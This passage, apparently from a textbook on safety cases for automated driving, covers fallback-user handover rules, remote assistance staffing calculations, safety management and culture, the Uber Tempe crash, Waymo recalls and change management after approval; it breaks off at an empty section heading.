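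Skill loss takes longer to appear than any of these experiments lasts. *Ironies of Automation* (Lisanne Bainbridge, 1983) explains that automation takes over the routine work that gives people practice and leaves them the cases its designers could not automate. A fallback user who drives for an hour a month would have to take over in fog that the automated system could not handle.

### The dispute over "suitably engaged"

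The UN rules, which UNECE's vehicle forum adopted in June 2026, require the system to check that the fallback user is "suitably engaged" before it gives up control. The rules base this check on contact with the steering wheel and a gaze directed at the area relevant to driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group accepted an explanation in spring 2026 that this area includes the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display, and that looking at one of these may be enough, depending on the feature and the situation.

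For the Sydney session in October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed changing the check. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the user would have to be physically positioned to operate the controls, instead of touching the wheel, and could move their gaze among several relevant areas. The user would also need to have shown an appropriate response to the transition.

The experiments best support requiring a response. The 21 drivers who crashed on the test track would have passed a check of hands and eyes, whereas a response at least shows that the person has understood the request. A manufacturer could object that the extra step takes time and that more handovers will end in a stop, perhaps in a motorway lane. If 2% of users miss the deadline, 100,000 cars that each make one handover a day would make 2,000 such stops daily. The strength of this objection depends on how much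 warning the system can give. An earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop, and some people in Eriksson and Stanton's study needed more than twice that.

The proposers want the car to give a warning that people can see and also hear or feel, and that grows stronger if the user does not react. The car would suspend any film or game it had allowed only because it was driving itself, though music and navigation could continue. An early notice to prepare would not count as the start of the handover, so manufacturers could give one without starting the full procedure. If the user had still not engaged when the time ran out, the car would go to a mitigated risk condition.

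They also propose that the system keep safe control until the handover is complete. It would gradually reduce its own steering and braking as the user takes over, and could increase them again if the vehicle began to respond unsafely. This protects a driver who jerks the wheel on waking up. But the system may be handing over because it cannot interpret the scene, and it would then have to judge whether the driver's swerve is a mistake or the right way round an obstacle it has not detected. Shared control also makes it harder to establish afterwards who was driving. The FIA, the international motoring federation, raises this concern more generally in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, asking regulators to keep responsibility clear and not to transfer it to the user while the system drives.

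The case for gradual transfer is therefore weaker than the case for requiring a response. It would be stronger with tests in which the driver is right and the system is wrong.

### Four kinds of remote support

The word "remote" covers several jobs that need different arguments. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in April 2026 WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, counted 19 references to remote functions in the draft UN regulation, which defined only one of them, remote termination. Britain's paper for the October session, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, sorts the terms into four categories. The examples and the last column below apply these categories to the shuttles.

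| Category | Who drives | Shuttle example | What the safety case must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote termination: disabling automated features until somebody lifts the ban | Nobody, once the shuttle has stopped | The company grounds the fleet after finding a brake fault | Every shuttle stops somewhere safe, and no outsider can send the command |
| Remote fleet management: observing the vehicles | The ADS | Staff watch a map and see a shuttle running late | Staff notice what the argument needs them to notice |
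| Remote assistance: giving the vehicle information | The ADS | An assistant confirms that a parked van is not about to move | The answer is prompt and correct, and the shuttle checks it against its own sensors |
| Remote driving: performing the driving task | A person elsewhere | Somebody steers the shuttle out of a blocked lane | The link is fast and reliable, and the driver sees enough |

A delay affects the last two very differently. If a remote driver's video and commands together lag by half a second, a shuttle at 40 km/h travels more than 5 metres before the driver's braking takes effect. The same lag barely matters to an assistant advising a stationary shuttle, but a wrong answer can send the shuttle towards a pedestrian, for example if the assistant mistakes an occupied crossing for an empty one.

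Other bodies divide the field differently. Australia's National Transport Commission (2024) uses remote driving, remote assistance and remote monitoring. The Law Commission's *Remote Driving* (2022) defines remote driving as a person outside the vehicle using connectivity to control it on a public road. *In use safety monitoring requirements for remote operation*, by the British transport research company TRL, also considers whether the operator, the vehicle or both have final authority. The shuttle company should record who has final authority for every command on the assistants' screens. A button marked "proceed" is assistance if the shuttle can reject the command, and comes close to remote driving if it cannot.

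Remote assistance also helps only with problems the shuttle detects. If low sun causes the software to classify a woman as a shadow, the shuttle sends no request for help, and she will have crossed or been hit before anyone in the control room can look.

### How many assistants?

One assistant may not be enough for a control room that receives 8 requests an hour, even if each takes only three minutes, because requests arrive at random and some will come while the assistant is busy. A formula that the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang devised for telephone exchanges can be used to calculate how often callers find everybody busy.

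The average number of busy assistants, *a*, is 8 × 3/60 = 0.4. With two assistants on duty, the share of requests that must wait is *a*²/(2 + *a*) = 0.16/2.4, or about 7%. The table also gives the share that wait more than a minute, because the shuttles' emergency claim relies on an assistant noticing a stranded shuttle within a minute.

| Requests per hour | Assistants | Have to wait | Wait over a minute |
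|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 40% | 33% |
| 8 | 2 | 7% | 4% |
| 16 | 2 | 23% | 15% |
| 40 | 4 | 17% | 9% |
| 40 | 5 | 6% | 2% |

One assistant is too few, and only one is left when either of two assistants takes a lunch break without cover. The more cautious software would produce 40 requests an hour. Two assistants could not keep up with that, and the company would need five to restore the earlier level of service.

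Adding staff makes vigilance a problem again. At 8 requests an hour, two assistants are busy for only a fifth of their shift and spend the rest watching screens on which almost nothing happens. The company should therefore make a stranded shuttle raise an alarm instead of relying on somebody to spot it. Assistants also need practice with rare calls. If a passenger collapses on board twice a year and eight assistants share the shifts, each takes such a call about once in four years.

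The formula also wrongly assumes that requests are independent. Suppose a power cut darkens the town's traffic lights and 14 shuttles stop at junctions and ask for help together. Two assistants, who can handle 40 requests an hour between them, need 21 minutes to answer them all. If each released shuttle reaches another dark junction after five minutes and asks again, the queue never clears. In each 21-minute cycle, a shuttle drives for five minutes, receives help for three and waits for 13, so fewer than four shuttles are moving at any moment. Waymo's cars blocked junctions in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025, when many asked for confirmation at once.

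Even with no queue, the 14 shuttles would keep five assistants busy, and no operator will employ five people all year for one bad evening. Changing the vehicle or the dispatch rules would be better. The shuttle could stop and give way at any junction where the signal is dark, or the company could recall the fleet as soon as a few shuttles report dark signals. Britain's paper also raises the possibility of new requirements for how an ADS performs when expected remote support does not arrive.

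### Passengers and people on the street

When a bus halts between stops, the driver tells passengers to wait. On a driverless shuttle, a passenger may open the emergency door after ten minutes at a standstill and step into traffic, and a calm recorded message may not stop them. The company can test this cheaply by stopping a shuttle on a closed road, without telling the volunteers on board why, and timing how long they stay. The volunteers should include wheelchair users, people with poor sight or hearing, and people who don't speak the language of the announcements.

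Pedestrians never agreed to take part and get no training. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a survey of 4,865 people in 26 Chinese provinces on marker lamps that show when a vehicle is driving itself. In the survey, 72.3% of pedestrians said they hesitated on seeing an automated vehicle, 78.1% of cyclists agreed that they would slow down, and 64.0% of drivers said they would change lanes to keep away. Behaviour on the street may differ from questionnaire answers, but these results undermine the assumption that people treat an automated vehicle like any other. A lamp that makes the vehicle easier to recognise could also cause sudden lane changes around it.

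Familiarity may then have the opposite effect. Once the townspeople learn that a shuttle always brakes, some will step out without looking. The earlier calculation allowed the shuttle to miss one pedestrian in a million, assuming it had to brake for one every 2 km. If people step out twice as often, the limit falls to one in two million, even though the shuttle has not changed.

### Claims about people that can be tested

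When a safety case claims that "the operator will intervene", a job description, training certificate or legal duty shows only that the operator should. A testable claim states who responds to what, how fast, how often and under which conditions. For the control room, the claim could be: "When a stopped shuttle requests help, an assistant starts on the request within 60 seconds in at least 95% of cases, at every hour of service, with two assistants on duty and no more than 8 requests an hour."

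The company can test this with unannounced drills. The statistics are the same as for kilometres driven without a fatal crash: 59 drills without a failure support the claim with 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. But the staffing table puts the success rate at about 96%, and a control room with that rate would get through 59 drills without a failure only about one time in ten. The company therefore needs either a third assistant or far more data. The shuttles make about 3,600 routine requests a month, which is enough data for those. Rare events still need drills, spread over all the assistants and including the last hour of a shift, because 59 successes by the best assistant would be weak evidence about the others.

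The draft UN guidance is uneven on user testing. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, proposals the European Commission submitted in April 2026 call for test users who reflect the system's expected users, not only engineers, and encourage manufacturers to explain the number of participants they choose with calculations. For tests of the fallback response, however, the Commission's revised text no longer refers to user numbers or statistical methods. A manufacturer could then justify its choice of scenarios carefully but test them with very few people.

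Assistants who do well in drills are still not an independent safeguard, because they see the street through the shuttle's cameras, and glare that blinds the shuttle can blind them too. The company should run the drills with both clear and washed-out video, and count it as a success when an assistant says "I can't see." The safety case should give assistants no credit for catching mistakes that the shuttle never reports.

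## Safety management and safety culture

A drill shows how well an assistant answered a call on one evening. The company's safety management determines whether anybody runs next month's drill, records the failures honestly and hires a third assistant when the data show that one is needed. Claim 4.1 in the shuttles' skeleton covers safety management, and most other claims depend on it because their evidence comes from the same company.

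### The four components of a safety management system

The usual model for a safety management system (SMS) comes from aviation. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, divides an SMS into four components in Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international flying. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, ground transport has adopted the same four. The muddy camera at the shuttle depot can illustrate them:

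- **Safety policy** sets out methods, processes and responsibilities. It names the person who may hold a shuttle back, and promises that the depot will pay no penalty for it.
- **Safety risk management** determines whether the company needs a new control or must change an old one. A cleaner reports mud on a camera, and an engineer works out how often this happens and introduces a nightly wash.
- **Safety assurance** checks that the controls still work and looks for new sources of risk. Somebody compares the wash records with the blockage warnings and notices that the washes have become less frequent.
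- **Safety promotion** covers training and communication. New cleaners learn why the camera matters, and the one who reported the mud hears what changed.

A safety management system (SMS) without assurance can look complete for years. For example, a company could have a policy, a wash procedure and trained cleaners without knowing that the washing had stopped.

Two changes show how an SMS differs from a safety case. If the company sends the same shuttles to a second town, it can keep its SMS but needs a new safety case for the new streets. If its safety manager leaves and nobody replaces her, the shuttles drive just as well the next morning, but the SMS has lost an important part.

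### Why a policy can't contain the culture

Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine whether people report, hear and act on safety concerns. The NTSB's similar definition covers the values, perceptions, attitudes and competencies of individuals and groups.

Whether dispatchers hold back a dirty shuttle depends more on what happened to the last one who tried than on a written policy that allows it. Others will follow her example if her manager thanked her, but will learn not to if he asked in front of everybody why the 7:40 was missing. A sentence such as "we encourage open reporting" is weak evidence of a good safety culture, because a company that punishes reporting would write the same sentence.

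The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Codes of Practice and Guidance* warns that the success of any safety system depends on a positive safety culture. British defence learned this from the loss of a Nimrod aircraft in 2006.

*Developing safety cooperation*, a paper on construction sites, cites the objection that safety culture is a tool for spreading management's values. A culture programme could, for instance, teach a depot's only cleaner to blame themselves for muddy cameras when there are twenty shuttles to clean. This is a good reason to examine managers at least as closely as cleaners, since managers decide whether anyone acts on a report.

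### What the UN rules ask for

The UN rules on automated driving, whose legal force differs between countries, rely heavily on safety management. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the working group told UNECE's vehicle forum that the drafts depended more on the safety management system (SMS), the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls this a "safety assurance" approach. The proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) makes the SMS and the safety case separate duties. Manufacturers must have the SMS audited, and it must cover the driving system's full life cycle, UN News reports.

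The draft guidance goes into more detail. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the approval authority, or a technical service working for it, would verify that the safety policy covers:

- principles and objectives;
- the risks inherent in the company's work on automated driving, throughout the life cycle;
- organisational structure and safety governance;
- evidence of commitment to safety;
- ways "to engage people within the organisation in the culture of safety".

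The last item sensibly covers what the company does to involve its staff, rather than having the company certify its own culture. Other parts of the guidance cover training, the competence of people whose decisions affect safety, and communication inside and outside the company. Outside communication includes what a company tells regulators after a crash, which the robotaxi company Cruise got badly wrong in 2023.

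Some proposed edits would weaken the guidance. One would replace a reference to "effective communication channels" with a reference to the existence of such channels. Another would replace the expectation that structured training actively develops competence with a reference to the existence and maintenance of training plans. The proposers present the new text on communication as streamlining. Auditors can check existence more easily than effectiveness, but a telephone line that cleaners are afraid to call would still meet the new wording.

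In May 2026, Germany and the UK proposed firmer requirements under the older UN regulation for automated lane keeping. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), manufacturers would have to show that their processes are in place, up to date and "being followed", and, at least every three years, that their safety management system still complies. Three years is a long interval for a company that changes its software and staffing every few months. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the European Commission submitted candidate amendments on 2 October 2026 that would harmonise the audit provisions.

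### From good management to a safe shuttle

It is tempting to argue that a company manages safety well and that its shuttle is therefore safe. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. **The company has an SMS with all four components.** An auditor can confirm this from documents and interviews.
2. **Staff follow it even when that costs time or money.** Documents can't show this, so the auditor has to watch people work.
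3. **A company that does so finds nearly all the hazards and rejects most bad evidence.** This is plausible, but "nearly all" is a share, and the number of hazards left also depends on how many there were to find.
4. **The company fixes what it finds or withdraws the shuttle.** An SMS lets managers accept a risk as well as remove it, and a fault can sit in the hazard log for a year with "accepted" beside it.
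5. **The remaining risk is acceptable.** Nothing in an SMS determines whether 0.7 injury crashes per million km is acceptable. That standard has to come from the safety case.

Good management makes evidence more trustworthy. Suppose the claim that a shuttle drives safely depends on ten independent test reports all being sound. If a well-run company produces one unsound report in 50, the chance that all ten are sound is 82%. If a badly run company produces one in five, the chance is 11%. A reader therefore has good reason to ask who wrote the reports before relying on them.

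A better-managed company doesn't necessarily build a safer shuttle. Suppose a well-run company finds and fixes 95% of hazards and a badly run one 70%. If the badly run company builds a simple shuttle with 40 hazards, 12 remain. If the well-run company builds an ambitious one with 400, 20 remain, so its shuttle may be more dangerous.

Like compliance with a standard, an audited safety management system (SMS) is a reason to trust the evidence in a safety case. An author who uses it as direct support for the claim "the shuttle drives safely" has left out the evidence about the shuttle itself.

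### The death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had equipped with its own automated driving system. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path and response |
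|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
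| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; the system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian. Its sensors had detected her in good time, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification, so it could not determine that she was walking steadily across the road. The design also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

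The braking rules made matters worse. If avoiding a collision required more than 7 m/s² of braking, the system waited one second before responding, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. If braking within that limit could no longer prevent the collision, the system did not brake hard to reduce the impact speed. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the braking system had no way to prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

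The operator was the remaining safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the driving time looking down, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin a response that prevented the crash.

The board gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also examined the company. ATG employed more than 1,000 people and had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in safety management. In autumn 2017, after a tablet made it easier to note unusual events, ATG had cut the crew from two people per car to one, which let it run more cars.

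ATG prohibited phones, and a camera in each car faced the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, usually only after somebody reported an infraction. ATG caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, but that count is a poor guide to how many others broke it. Nobody had reported this operator, and she had received a performance award a few months earlier.

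Checking would have taken little work. If the operator looked down for a similar share of her other trips, ten still images from random moments of one trip would have had a 98% chance of showing her looking down at least once. Tempe had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, so each supervisor would have looked at about 160 images in one round of checks.

ATG also knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks, a hazard its software did not account for. Its instructors trained operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they met such people routinely. The fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. Risk management is meant to pass this kind of knowledge from operators to software developers.

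The NTSB concluded that ATG's inadequate safety culture created conditions that contributed to the crash, and specifically to the operator's long distraction. It inferred the poor culture from evidence such as the missing safety staff, the unwatched videos and a drug-testing policy that ATG applied sporadically. It also listed as contributing factors the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

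Uber stopped road tests the next day. When it resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, it had made many changes:

- **Software:** the system kept a person's earlier positions after a reclassification, allowed for crossing anywhere, and no longer suppressed emergency braking. Volvo's systems stayed on.
- **Supervision:** two people rode in each car, and a new camera sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.
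- **Organisation:** an independent safety department took over training and operational safety. Any employee could report a concern and ask for testing to stop. ATG also began to build an SMS, which it expected to finish by 2024.

In Uber's own simulation, the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is good evidence about that crash, but it is of little help in predicting the next one, which will probably have a different cause. The NTSB thought the organisational changes might bring the most long-term benefit, but there was little time for that benefit to appear at Uber, which agreed in December 2020 to sell its self-driving unit, ATG, to Aurora.

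### Safety work and the safety of work

ATG's phone rule appeared in a policy booklet, and trainers went through it in the first week. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) call this kind of activity safety work, which organisations do primarily to manage safety. They distinguish it from the safety of work, which is the prevention of injury, and argue that safety work is primarily a performance, which may also prevent injuries.

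Safety work can be social, demonstrated, administrative or physical. At a depot for autonomous passenger vehicles, a poster about caring for passengers would be social safety work, an audit file for the regulator would be demonstrated, a rule about washing cameras would be administrative, and fitting a camera washer would be physical. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative work, and had difficulty doing physical work within their organisations. They often could not state an objective for their tasks, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice.

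To import a shuttle without a steering wheel, the operator Keolis told NHTSA that trained attendants would always be in a position to take control. The shuttle had a minor crash in Las Vegas on its first day of service. The NTSB (2021) recounted in comments to NHTSA that investigators found the attendant could not easily reach the manual controller. Keolis's declaration addressed the import rules but did not ensure that the attendant had the controller within reach.

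The blog post *Smoke Screen Safety* rejects the four kinds and argues that safety means helping people tackle risk. This is mostly a dispute about definitions and does not affect the finding about how safety staff spend their time.

Some safety paperwork prevents injuries indirectly. An approval authority can refuse a dangerous vehicle only if it sees the evidence, and a record of failed drills can persuade a manager to hire another assistant. Rae and Provan's view allows for this. In a podcast quoted on My Podcast Data, they say they are fairly sure that much safety activity has some effect, "but we don't know which bits". A company that accepted this would keep its procedures for now and check whether anyone acts differently because of each one. A nightly wash record, for example, would pass this check if an engineer acted on the gaps in it rather than just filing it.

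Regulators face the same question. Comcare's *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, a session that the Australian workplace safety regulator held with Provan and Rae, examined what evidence inspectors rely on when they try to influence front-line work through management systems. The UN rules also act on front-line work through management systems, so it is important that their audits cover work on the depot floor.

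### Measuring a culture, and gaming the measures

A safety case needs evidence that people report problems and managers act on them. Each of the common measures provides some evidence, but a company that wants a good score can distort any of them.

A rise in staff reports can mean more danger or more trust, so the number becomes useful when compared with an independent count of events. Suppose the shuttles' logs show 60 cases a month in which a door touched a passenger, and staff reported 15. If reports rise to 30 while the logs still show 60, staff are reporting half the cases instead of a quarter, which is an improvement. A bonus for incident-free months would discourage reporting, and a quota would encourage trivial reports, such as complaints about wet floors. The share of cases reported can be measured only for events that the shuttles record.

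Decisions to stop work show how people act when safety conflicts with keeping the service running. If dispatchers held back 20 shuttles last quarter but had a spare ready in 19 cases, those 19 cases show only that they will stop a shuttle when they can replace it. The auditor should also find out who overruled a stop, how long the shuttle stayed in the depot, and whether the dispatcher got worse shifts afterwards. Managers can inflate the count by logging routine cleaning as a stop. They can also talk a dispatcher out of a stop by telephone, which leaves no record, so the auditor has to ask dispatchers about the shuttles they nearly held back.

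Surveys reveal attitudes that logs don't record. The most useful result is often a gap between groups, for example if 90% of managers but only 40% of cleaners believe that a cleaner can stop a shuttle on a busy morning. But frightened staff give reassuring answers, especially if a supervisor hands out the forms or a depot has only six cleaners, who are easy to identify. Low response rates also make the results uncertain. If 40 of 100 employees reply and 36 of them trust management, the share of all employees who trust management could be anywhere from 36% to 96%.

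An independent auditor can test whether managers act on safety reports by choosing some at random and tracing each one to a repair or a stated reason for not making one. If managers ignore one report in ten, a sample of 20 will miss the problem 12% of the time, and a sample of 30 about 4%. The company can weaken the audit by tidying its files or rehearsing its staff before an announced visit, or by hiring an auditor who hopes for next year's contract. Unannounced visits help, especially at five in the morning, when the dispatcher is deciding which shuttles may leave.

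The company can then replace "we have a positive safety culture" with claims that evidence could disprove. For example, it could claim that staff report at least half of the door contacts that the shuttles record, and that every report gets an answer within a week. The company should not tie managers' pay to these figures, because that would give the people who supply the evidence a reason to improve the figures without improving safety at the depot.

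### The American call for mandatory systems

After Tempe, the NTSB recommended that Uber complete its SMS and that NHTSA require every company testing automated vehicles to submit a safety self-assessment, which NHTSA would evaluate. Submission was voluntary, and by late 2019 only 16 companies had submitted an assessment, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. In February 2021 the NTSB still classified NHTSA's response to these recommendations as unacceptable.

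In a letter of 22 July 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for "mandatory Safety Management Systems (SMS)" and national data sharing (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the same passage asks Congress to lift caps on deployment and to set up a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws. Mandatory SMS would therefore have to make up for looser limits elsewhere, and the passage does not specify who would audit the systems.

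The call is a request to Congress, and only legislation or a federal rule could make it binding. Duffy hoped to attach his priorities to the renewal of the surface transport law, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026, or to a short-term extension. In July the renewal bill had no date for a floor vote, according to Columbia Gorge News. By 7 August the Senate was poised to pass a funding extension, according to a news item on *Transportation Secretary Updates Congress on Priorities*, a page from the road builders' association ARTBA.

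NHTSA's own work on safety management systems (SMS) consists of voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that on 31 July the agency opened a consultation on new guidance for automated driving, which may include a chapter on SMS, and that it is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

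## Managing change after approval

A safety case describes one version of a system in one setting. The shuttles' case covers a particular software release, a particular camera and a list of streets, and its test results apply only to that combination. Claim 4.2 in the skeleton is that nobody changes the combination before checking every claim the change affects. The safety management system provides the people who do this checking.

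Several kinds of change can make a safety case out of date:

- A software release can alter behaviour that nobody meant to touch.
- Retraining gives a model new parameters, so its old test scores describe a network that has left the road.
- A new sensor produces different images from those the company used to train and test its software.
- A new city has other junctions, habits and weather. In April 2026 a Waymo car in San Antonio recognised a flooded lane and slowed down but still drove into the water, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026).
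- Traffic can change on the old streets, for example when people learn that a shuttle always brakes.
- A new supplier can deliver a lens that meets the specification but has a coating that scatters low sunlight.

The company knows when its next release is due, but it gets no notice of outside changes, such as teenagers starting to step in front of shuttles for fun. It therefore needs a procedure for the changes it makes and measurements that detect the others.

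### Retraining the pedestrian detector

Suppose the company adds 30,000 low-sun images to its training data and retrains the detector that mistook a woman in a dark coat for a shadow.

The company first describes the change. It records the new data and the reason for adding them, and lists what should stay the same: the camera, the radar, the planning software and the brakes. Somebody has to check that list, because the new network may also change the system's timing. If it needs 80 milliseconds per frame instead of 50, the vote over five frames takes 150 milliseconds longer, and at 40 km/h the shuttle travels another 1.7 metres before it reacts.

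Engineers then trace the change through the argument, from the detector up to claim 2.2 on performance limits. They also have to find everything else that depends on the detector, which is easier to forget. The shuttle asks for help more often when the detector is uncertain, so the control room's workload in claim 3.2 may change. The company set its rain limit using crash rates estimated with the old detector. The approval certificate may name the old software version.

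For each piece of evidence on these paths, the company decides what to redo.

| Evidence from the old version | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brake tests and hardware failure rates | Keep | The detector plays no part in carrying out a braking command |
| Door interlock tests | Keep, after a check | The interlock must have its own sensors |
| Pedestrian counts on each street | Keep | They describe the town |
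| Scores on the hidden test images | Redo all | Retraining can change every parameter |
| Calculation for the five-frame vote | Redo | It depends on how often errors coincide |
| 400 track runs with the dummy pedestrian | Repeat a sample | Stopping distances still hold, but detection distances may not |
| Recorded drives | Keep the recordings, redo the results | The new detector can process the same images |
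| Drills with remote assistants | Keep if requests stay at one per 50 km | More requests would mean longer waits |

The company has to rerun the test on all the hidden images, even if it changed the data only for low sun. Suppose the old detector missed 700 pedestrians in 10,000 images and the new one misses 500. If the new detector finds 600 of the 700, it also misses 400 people whom the old one found. Most of those 400 could be wheelchair users at night, so the company has to compare the versions group by group.

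The hidden images also become a less reliable test as more versions are tested on them. If an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 14 unsafe versions passes is 51%. Testers therefore have to replace some of the images regularly.

The recordings are more valuable. The fleet has to brake for about 3,000 pedestrians a day, so nearly three years of recordings would contain the three million encounters needed to test the target of one miss in a million. The new detector could process them in days. However, if the company labels the recordings with the old detector, the count will leave out the pedestrians that detector missed. And if the company fits a new camera, it can't use the recordings as evidence unless it shows that the two cameras produce similar enough images.

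A reviewer who did not work on the change then checks the trace as well as the results, and must be free to refuse the release. If any application condition has changed, such as the request rate, the operator must also agree.

The company releases the new version in stages, starting with two shuttles for ten days. They cover 6,000 km, some of which should be in low sun with a safety driver on board. If neither shuttle brakes hard without reason, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that such braking happens less than once every 2,000 km. The trial is too short to test the target for missed pedestrians, which allows one miss every 2 million km. Staged release catches frequent mistakes, but the argument about rare ones still depends on the images, the recordings and the track tests. During the staged release, the company should also keep the timetable that avoids the east–west street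 after dawn, so that it changes only one thing at a time.

Before the trial starts, the company writes down what would make it go back to the old version, such as two late detections in one day on the same shuttle. Managers should choose this trigger beforehand because they are reluctant to withdraw an improvement once they have announced it. Going back works only if the old software can still read the current maps and the old safety case, including its restrictions, is still in force.

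### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars did so until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how they predict what other road users intend to do. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, traces the fault to the effect of the new predictions on an existing feature that moves the cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

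When NHTSA opened an investigation because of the Atlanta incident, it said the car had driven round the front of the bus and past its extended stop arm while students were getting off.

Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the company deployed the release broadly. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such cases and found the cause. A safety committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for the bus. On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board decided on a formal recall. The cars had hit nobody, but Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault.

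A safety case could have exposed the fault before the release if it had included a specific claim that the car stays stopped until the bus withdraws its signals, and had linked that claim to every feature that can make a waiting car move. The claim "the car obeys traffic law" is too general to identify a particular test. The August release changed prediction, which the priority-vehicle feature depends on, so an engineer following the links would have reached the school-bus claim in two steps and repeated its tests. Those tests would still have missed the fault if they ended as soon as the car stopped. The recall report does not describe Waymo's tests before the release, so it is unclear whether the specific claim, the links or a long enough test was missing.

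A longer staged release would have helped only a little. Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, so 12 citations in 50 days is one per 1.2 million miles. With the new software on a tenth of the fleet, Waymo would have waited about six weeks for the first citation. Counting cases that the police did not see would shorten the wait, but Waymo would have to look for them.

The report lists no restriction on driving near schools during the 56 days between the first known case and the complete fix. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) cites 19 incidents that Austin's school district had documented and asks whether Waymo had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. A timetable like the one that keeps the shuttles from running when the sun is low would have removed most of the danger from the first day.

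The violations also continued after the fix. Waymo believed that the update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses, but the Austin district reported five more incidents in November 2025, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Citations are a weak measure because somebody has to see the violation, and the months since March include the school summer holidays.

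Some cases may have had a different cause. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts six cases in the city since May 2025, and the August release can't have caused any that came before it. An engineer who finds one convincing cause can stop looking too early. The comparison with human drivers is also a poor reason for confidence under the shuttle company's chosen standard, because a competent and careful driver doesn't pass a stopped school bus.

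### Lifting a restriction

Narrowing the ODD is usually the fastest response to a fault. After the flood in San Antonio, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps on the same day, while its engineers worked on the software. But deciding when to lift the restriction requires evidence as much as a release does.

Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, and the company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars identified and responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles.

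In November California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after further incidents in construction zones, and the company stopped freeway driving throughout the United States. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo then issued another recall over closed lanes and that the remedy was still in development.

A company can guard against this by deciding, when it imposes a restriction, what evidence it will need to lift it. For the freeways, that could have been a set number of passes through real construction zones in more than one city, with a safety driver on board.

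### Indicators tied to claims

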